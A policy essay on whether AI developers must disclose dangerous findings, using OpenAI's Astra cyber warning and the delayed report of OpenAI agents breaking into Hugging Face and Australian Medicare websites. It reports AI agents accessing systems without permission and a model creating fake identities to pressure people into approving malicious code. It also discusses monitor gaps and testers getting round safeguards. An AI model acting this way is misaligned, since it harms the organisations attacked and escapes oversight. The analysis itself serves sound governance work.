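OpenAI gave its warning earlier, while its new model was still in development. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

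On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios first. The public heard about the suspicion before government agencies and outside safety organisations had tested the model for these capabilities.

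*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence OpenAI gathered over the next 25 days. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. Experts then watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and gain full control of an operating system.

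On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later it released the model, with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities, and published the *Safety overview* (2026).

California's law would have let OpenAI wait until the release to publish its findings, so the August statement is a clear case of a developer volunteering a danger early. OpenAI also accepted some disruption, announcing at the same time that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. But it was telling customers and investors that it had built something unusually powerful, as Anthropic had with its warning, and the dates can't show how much that influenced the decision to disclose early.

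### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI was much slower to disclose an incident that could only embarrass it. In July 2026 its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI then searched the records of its earlier tests and training runs and found that another agent had got into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The timeline below comes mostly from emails and text messages that the government released in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

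| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears about it | 92 |
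| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI had missed a more obvious opportunity to disclose the break-in about a week earlier, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The security team had known about the break-in for weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

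Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff chose the inbox because they had seen the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

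Wanting to be sure of the facts is understandable, because early accounts can be wrong. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the Prime Minister announced the break-in, his deputy said that agents' visits to three other government websites looked entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, including some that was not public.

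But OpenAI had not waited for certainty about Astra when, in August, it publicly disclosed a capability it could not rule out. That same week, its security team was recording a break-in that had already happened. The company did not disclose the break-in for another month. The Medicare email named a victim and admitted wrongdoing, while the Astra statement did neither. This difference in timing is what one would expect if embarrassment delayed disclosure, but two cases are too few to prove that it did.

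Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it has all the facts. It had recently reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, because it had begun monitoring training in real time. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI made it under heavy public criticism.

The government was not eager for publicity either. The released messages show that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement. Telling an authority about a danger may therefore do little to inform the public, at least at first.

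### What the Australian review recommended

The Prime Minister had ordered a rapid review by government agencies, separate from the parliamentary inquiry. On 10 November he accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents caused by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that this acceptance does not yet create a duty or set a start date.

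According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, and the government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. As in the factory example, leniency encourages reporting only if companies face a penalty for staying silent, and silence has carried little legal risk so far. Australian police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime.

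The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny. Much of what the public knows about the delay comes from emails and messages that the government released on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites and told the committee that it had found none. That is more informative than no report, but it relies on the company's own account of its search.

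Outsiders are sometimes the first to report a risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to press people into approving malicious code for an open-source project, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Because the institute had studied the model itself, the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's account.

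### Late reports and missing ones

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about risks than most competitors, but in 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI, released models before publishing safety reports for them or without publishing any. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety tests about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August.

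Critics noticed each gap almost at once, because anyone can see when a model is on sale without its report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a public commitment on safety. A large developer that leaves a similar gap now could breach California's SB 53.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic measure of how much companies disclose. It uses 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company builds its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4%. Companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised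 the average by nearly ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse, but part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the questions were new, some of the others were stricter, and the mix of companies was different. There is clearer evidence of a decline where companies stopped publishing something they had published before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

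Companies scored 40% on average on questions about their models' capabilities and 32% on questions about risks. The gap is modest, and the two sets of questions differ. Two questions with almost the same wording allow a better comparison. They cover whether a company tested its model before release and published the results at release. Of the 13 companies, 12 did this for capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did it for risks.

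Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while publishing risks may invite lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this kind of selective disclosure when firms are allowed to hide bad results. But Anthropic and OpenAI each scored higher on risks (60%) than on capabilities (25%), so the two developers behind the best-known warnings of 2026 were already unusual in 2025.

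The index covers only large companies, and many people use models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, a document that describes the model, and 75.2% of the models had some safety-specific information. Much of this information was of little use, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" with no account of how it was tested. Popular models were no better documented than the rest, which suggests that demand from users does not push developers to say more.

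### Counting the findings nobody reports

It would be useful to know how often developers find a danger and keep quiet. If they disclose D findings and hide H, the share they hide is

H / (D + H).

The public record shows only how many findings developers have disclosed, so it can't establish what share they have withheld. If they have published ten, they may have withheld none, or 90, which would be 90% of the total. Neither count includes what they would have found with tests that nobody ran. The transparency index has the same limitation, because a company scores zero for risk testing whether it never tested its model or tested it and said nothing.

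The recorded delays probably also make developers look faster to disclose than they are, because they cover only findings that were eventually disclosed. We can calculate that OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare break-in only because it did report it. A finding that a company has hidden for two years and still not reported is left out of any average.

The number of incidents a developer discloses depends heavily on how thoroughly it searches its records. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The search was costing over $500,000 a day. A developer with the same number of incidents that never searched would have had almost nothing to report and might have looked safer. A long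 list of disclosures may therefore mean that a company has dangerous models, that it searches carefully, or both.

How likely outsiders are to discover what a developer has not disclosed depends on the kind of danger. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, but Services Australia did not notice the agent on its website, and Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email. If a developer learns in its own laboratory that a model could help someone make a virus, and then shelves the model, there is no victim who could notice and no release that would draw attention to the missing report.

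## How far does the asymmetry apply to AI developers?

An AI developer may test its model and find that the model could help someone make a virus. Like the woman who tested positive for a BRCA1 variant, the developer chose to look for a risk, found one, and may lose money by disclosing it. Many legal systems let the woman withhold her result from insurers. If the same reasons protected the developer, it could withhold its result from everyone, including the people the virus might kill.

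| Her reason for silence | Can the developer claim it? |
|---|---|
| She did not create the risk | No, because it trained the model |
| The risk falls mainly on her | No, it falls mainly on strangers |
| The fact concerns her own body | No, though a test report may reveal trade secrets |
| Disclosure may cost her a basic good | Rarely, since it mostly costs the company money |
| She may have reasons not to know | Only if the test is itself dangerous |
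| A duty to tell may deter testing | In part |

### Why most of her reasons fail for a company

Unlike the woman, who inherited her variant, the developer decided what its model would learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Developers can reply that they often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) supports this, noting that new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected for some time. Failing to foresee a capability may excuse a developer for having made a dangerous model, but it doesn't excuse keeping quiet after discovering the danger.

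The variant threatens the woman's own life, and an insurer that never hears about it loses only money. The virus could infect anyone, not just the developer's employees. The developer is therefore more like the pilot with a suspect heart, who must not keep flying passengers without finding out whether he is fit to fly.

Unlike a company's test results, a genetic result is also a fact about the woman's body. American law already denies companies the personal privilege against self-incrimination. Companies do have trade secrets, though, and a detailed test report might show rivals how a company trained its model. The company can protect its secrets by leaving those details out. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a safety incident report describe the hazardous use but not the model's architecture, data or training methods. Health officials don't need that information to prepare for a virus.

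The woman could lose the life insurance she needs to buy a home if she discloses her risk, while a developer that discloses would lose sales and some of its reputation and might have to delay a release. The developer's losses matter to employees and investors, but they are ordinary business losses, and most of the American state duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer has a better complaint if it reports a danger while a rival with an equally dangerous model keeps quiet and takes its customers. Kolt and colleagues expect the fear of this to keep some developers out of voluntary schemes. A rule that bound both companies would remove the unfairness, so the complaint supports compulsory reporting.

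The woman might also have preferred not to know, because she would have to live with the knowledge. A company can't dread a result in that way; the closest it can come is worrying that the test itself is dangerous. Testers may train a model further on virology to see how far it could help with a virus, and somebody could then steal the more dangerous model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that evaluations can spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. A developer might reasonably skip a particular test for this reason. But it would then have to act as though the result were bad, for example by keeping its strictest biology safeguards on the model, just as a pilot might stop flying instead of having his heart checked.

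### Testing less, or less hard

If people must report what a genetic test finds, some of them won't take it. AI developers can make the same argument about evaluating their models, and in one respect their case is stronger. A BRCA1 test gives much the same answer whoever runs it, but the results of a capability evaluation depend on how long the testers try, how skilled they are and which version of the model they have. A developer can therefore avoid a reportable result by testing badly as well as by not testing.

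Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list ways to do this. A developer can make little effort to draw out the capability, skip the relevant tests, or leave out key results. It can also give outside testers a weaker version of the model, or one trained to refuse dangerous requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes a similar problem, in which a developer publishes only results obtained with safeguards switched on, making its model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

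Outsiders may struggle to tell a careless test from a careful one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. A test that finds no such capability is therefore weak evidence of its absence unless readers know how thoroughly the testers looked.

Some invented figures illustrate the developer's incentive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a beginner make a virus. If it could, a quick evaluation would have a 30% chance of revealing the danger, and a thorough one would have a 90% chance. The thorough evaluation costs $6 million more than the quick one, and reporting a bad result costs the developer $100 million in lost sales and legal fees. Let V be the value to the developer of finding the danger before release.

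The thorough evaluation raises the chance of finding the danger from 6% to 18%. If the developer can keep the result private, the extra effort pays when

0.12 × V > $6 million,

so V must be more than $50 million. If it has to report, the condition becomes

0.12 × (V − $100 million) > $6 million,

and V must be more than $150 million. A developer that values the warning at $100 million would test thoroughly if it could stay silent, but not if it had to report.

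The public would also learn less from a clean result if the evaluation was quick. A thorough evaluation that finds no sign of the capability lowers the chance that the model has it from 20% to about 2%, while a quick one that finds no sign lowers it only to about 15%. In either case, the developer could truthfully announce that it had found no sign of danger.

Developers also choose how closely to watch their models during training and use. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that break their limits, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two disclosed cases. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. These gaps may not have been deliberate, but a strict reporting duty could give a developer a reason to leave such gaps open.

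It is uncertain whether developers would respond by testing less. That prediction comes from economic models, such as Polinsky and Shavell's, and from the behavior of patients who avoid genetic tests. Kolt and colleagues raise the same worry without offering data. They also suggest that compulsory reporting of test results could have an opposite effect, by discouraging developers from racing ahead at the expense of safety.

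Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't give the developer a right to silence. The woman bears most of the loss herself when she avoids a test, but when the developer avoids one, the loss falls on the people its model might harm. Those people need the testing, but if somebody can get it done another way, they have no reason to accept the developer's silence in exchange for it.

### Other ways to get the testing done

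A government could require developers to test their models. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI has proposed compulsory evaluations by CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under this plan the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be weak if the centre had too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

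Most of the support for required testing comes from economic theory and experience with drugs. Europe's duty to test AI models has been enforceable only since August 2026. A testing requirement also does not determine how hard the testers try, as Merck's early trials of Vioxx showed.

The evidence for using outside evaluators is more direct. David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. He found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They also report that British and American government testers found ways round safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them examine, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

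These examples show that outsiders find things developers miss, but the companies had invited these testers to look for flaws they wanted to fix. A developer that did not want anyone to discover the virus capability might not invite outside testers, or might choose lenient ones. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models how well tests track a growing danger, leaves open whether existing incentives encourage poor audits.

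The case for leniency towards developers that report their own findings rests on analogy. Kolt and colleagues model their proposed protection from liability on environmental and financial law. American factories reported more violations when offered leniency for doing so, but mainly when inspectors were already watching them. Under Anthropic's framework, obeying federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. That is compatible with Kolt and colleagues' proposal if the leniency covers only the report.

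Developers also have their own reasons to test. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company benefits from finding a problem before it leads to an incident or a penalty, and some customers may refuse to buy an untested model. Such reasons raise V in the invented figures. Some direct evidence supports this reply. California already required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and OpenAI released Astra. Both companies tested for dangerous capabilities anyway and published alarming results, so the duty to publish doesn't stop every developer from testing seriously. But these two companies were unusually open about risks before the law applied, and nobody can observe how hard they would have tested without it.

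### When a warning helps an attacker

A public warning about a dangerous capability can itself do harm, because someone who wants to make a virus may learn from it which model to use and how to question it. Genetic testing has no close parallel, since an insurer that learns of the woman's BRCA1 variant may charge her more but can't use the result to cause cancer.

How useful the warning is to an attacker depends mostly on how detailed it is.

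| What the developer reveals | How it could help an attacker | Who could use it for protection |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed a danger threshold | It shows which model to try or steal | The public, customers and officials |
| The laboratory steps where the model helps most | It shows which problems to give the model | Health officials and companies that sell synthetic DNA |
| The methods that drew out the capability | The attacker can copy them | Evaluators who need to check the result |
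| Weaknesses in the safeguards | The attacker can get round them | The developer's security staff and trusted testers |

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as potentially too sensitive to share. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help both human attackers and misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

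Deciding what to tell rival developers is harder. They have good reason to want a warning, because their own models may have the same capability. But *Model evaluation for extreme risks* points out that dangerous capabilities often go with general ability. A rival that sees the virus result may realise it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. It might be enough to tell rivals which danger to test for, but not how well the model did.

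All of this gives the developer reasons to tell fewer people, or to tell them less, but rarely a reason to tell nobody. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a government coordinator, with the aim of giving defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability. Defenders need that time because, as chips and training methods improve, more companies can afford to train a model as capable as today's best.

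Shelving the model doesn't remove the danger either. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training normally leaves copies of a model on many machines, and that nobody can reliably prove a company has deleted them all. If someone steals a copy, officials who never heard about the virus result will not know what the thief has.

The danger of misuse could justify withholding the result from officials who were likely to leak it or use it badly. Kolt and colleagues say government recipients must be able to keep secrets, understand the information, act on it and remain independent. A government that wanted the capability for its own weapons might not meet these requirements. The developer could then look for another recipient, such as an independent expert body.

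Developers can also use the danger of misuse as an excuse to withhold information, since they may benefit from silence. Anthropic's framework would let them remove from their published reports details that endanger public safety, but they would have to say what kind of details they had removed. An independent evaluator with the full report would then say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. This seems a good safeguard, because the evaluator can challenge an excessive redaction without revealing the details.

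### The virus result in four cases

A developer that finds the virus capability in an evaluation it chose to run should tell health officials promptly, because people who never hear about the risk may lose their lives. It still has the best claim to lenient treatment, since it looked when it could have stayed ignorant. Kronman would let an oil company in a similar position keep its survey secret, but the landowner in his example loses only a better price.

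American federal law generally doesn't require AI developers to disclose the risks they discover. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless the discovery involves a data breach, harm to consumers or some other specific trigger. A bill from Congressman Nathaniel Moran would require developers of designated models to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers could file an early account in good faith and add to it later. Because the duty would apply only after discovery, it would fall most heavily on the developers that search hardest for dangerous capabilities. Congress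 could offset that by providing a safe harbour and requiring their rivals to test too.

If an outside evaluator finds the capability, the developer no longer decides alone whether anyone hears about it. Like the doctors who treated ABC's father, the evaluator owes one party confidentiality and knows of a danger to others. It has less reason to hesitate than they did, because the confidentiality protects a company's business rather than a patient's private life.

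Anthropic drafted a federal bill in 2026 that would require evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The word "imminent" may be too narrow, because a risk found in a model still in the laboratory might not qualify, even though reporting it then would give officials the most time to prepare. The duty might also lead developers to show evaluators less. The bill partly addresses this by requiring regular outside reviews, so a developer could not stop inviting evaluators.

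An uninvited researcher who finds the same capability may owe the developer no confidentiality but could lose their account for testing the model. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can fix this without waiting for a law, by explicitly permitting good-faith testing and promising not to retaliate.

If the law required the evaluation, the developer has few grounds to object to reporting the results. It can't say that the duty punishes it for choosing to investigate, and its rivals have to run the same test. The objections to forcing a genetic test on the woman don't apply to a company. The remaining concern is the quality of the test, so officials need to know how the testers worked as well as what they found, including whether they switched off the safeguards and how long they tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* aims to give outsiders enough information to judge the quality of an evaluation.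 Some of those details would also help an attacker, so the full account should go to officials and trusted evaluators, with a shorter version for the public.

A developer that decided not to test has no result to disclose, so a duty triggered by knowledge does not apply to it. Whether it did wrong depends on its reasons and on what it does next. A small model that plans delivery routes does not need a virology evaluation. But a developer is wilfully ignorant if it suspects its model is highly capable in virology and skips the evaluation to avoid a reportable result. On Sarch's account, it could be as much to blame as a developer that knew, because it could easily have checked and the possible harm is enormous.

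An insurer can account for the untested sister's risk in her premium, but the public has no similar protection against an untested model. The law could require a developer that had not tested its model to tell officials so, explain why, and use the safeguards that a bad result would have required. If the developer advertised the model as safe, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as deceptive, but a developer that made no such claim would be harder to catch. Peter Barnett argues for compulsory reporting partly because, without it, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

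### Compulsory reports or voluntary sharing?

Supporters of compulsory reporting can argue that when reporting is voluntary, the developers officials most need to hear from are the least likely to report, because a company with a frightening result and poor safeguards has the most to lose by coming forward. Barnett and Scher treat it as an open question whether companies would tell the government about evidence that their systems were dangerous. The people at risk can't get this information by asking for it, as a hospital might before buying a thousand heaters, because most of them have no dealings with the company.

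In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a related case on the company's behalf. He says the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and he wants Congress to replace that arrangement with national requirements, including clear rules on reporting incidents. OpenAI has a commercial interest in binding its rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. When a developer accepts a duty it could have opposed, that is some evidence that the duty is bearable.

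Those who favour voluntary, confidential sharing can reply that early results are often uncertain. If OpenAI had faced a penalty for a late or mistaken report, it might have waited for its lawyers before announcing its early suspicion about Astra, and then written as little as possible. Officials may learn more from a frank conversation about a suspicion than from a carefully worded report a month later.

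A reporting duty is also hard to define. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague duty may bring in too many reports, and it may also discourage some companies from reporting because they fear that the legal protections won't cover what they report. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

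Another advantage of voluntary sharing is that it can begin without a new law. Under a voluntary White House scheme, developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, so that officials can test the models' hacking abilities, according to Enterprise DNA. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. Supporters of voluntary sharing can also point to the two million reports in the American aviation system. But a pilot who reports a near miss was usually on the plane, while a developer's managers face no comparable personal danger from a model that could help make a virus.

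Much of the case for voluntary sharing rests on confidentiality, but a compulsory report can be confidential too. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* allows for both compulsory and voluntary reports to the same coordinator. A legislature could require developers to report clear results, such as a model crossing a set threshold in a required evaluation, and let them share weaker suspicions voluntarily with some legal protection. The virus result would then have to reach health officials, while OpenAI could still discuss its early doubts about Astra frankly and voluntarily.

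The line between a clear result and a suspicion would still cause disputes, and a developer might describe a result as uncertain to avoid reporting it. But under a voluntary system, the developer would have no duty to report at all. When many strangers could die, that is a stronger objection to a voluntary system than the risk of some unnecessary reports is to a mandatory one. Congress has not chosen between these approaches. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, but that the shape of any new AI policy was still unclear at the start of December.
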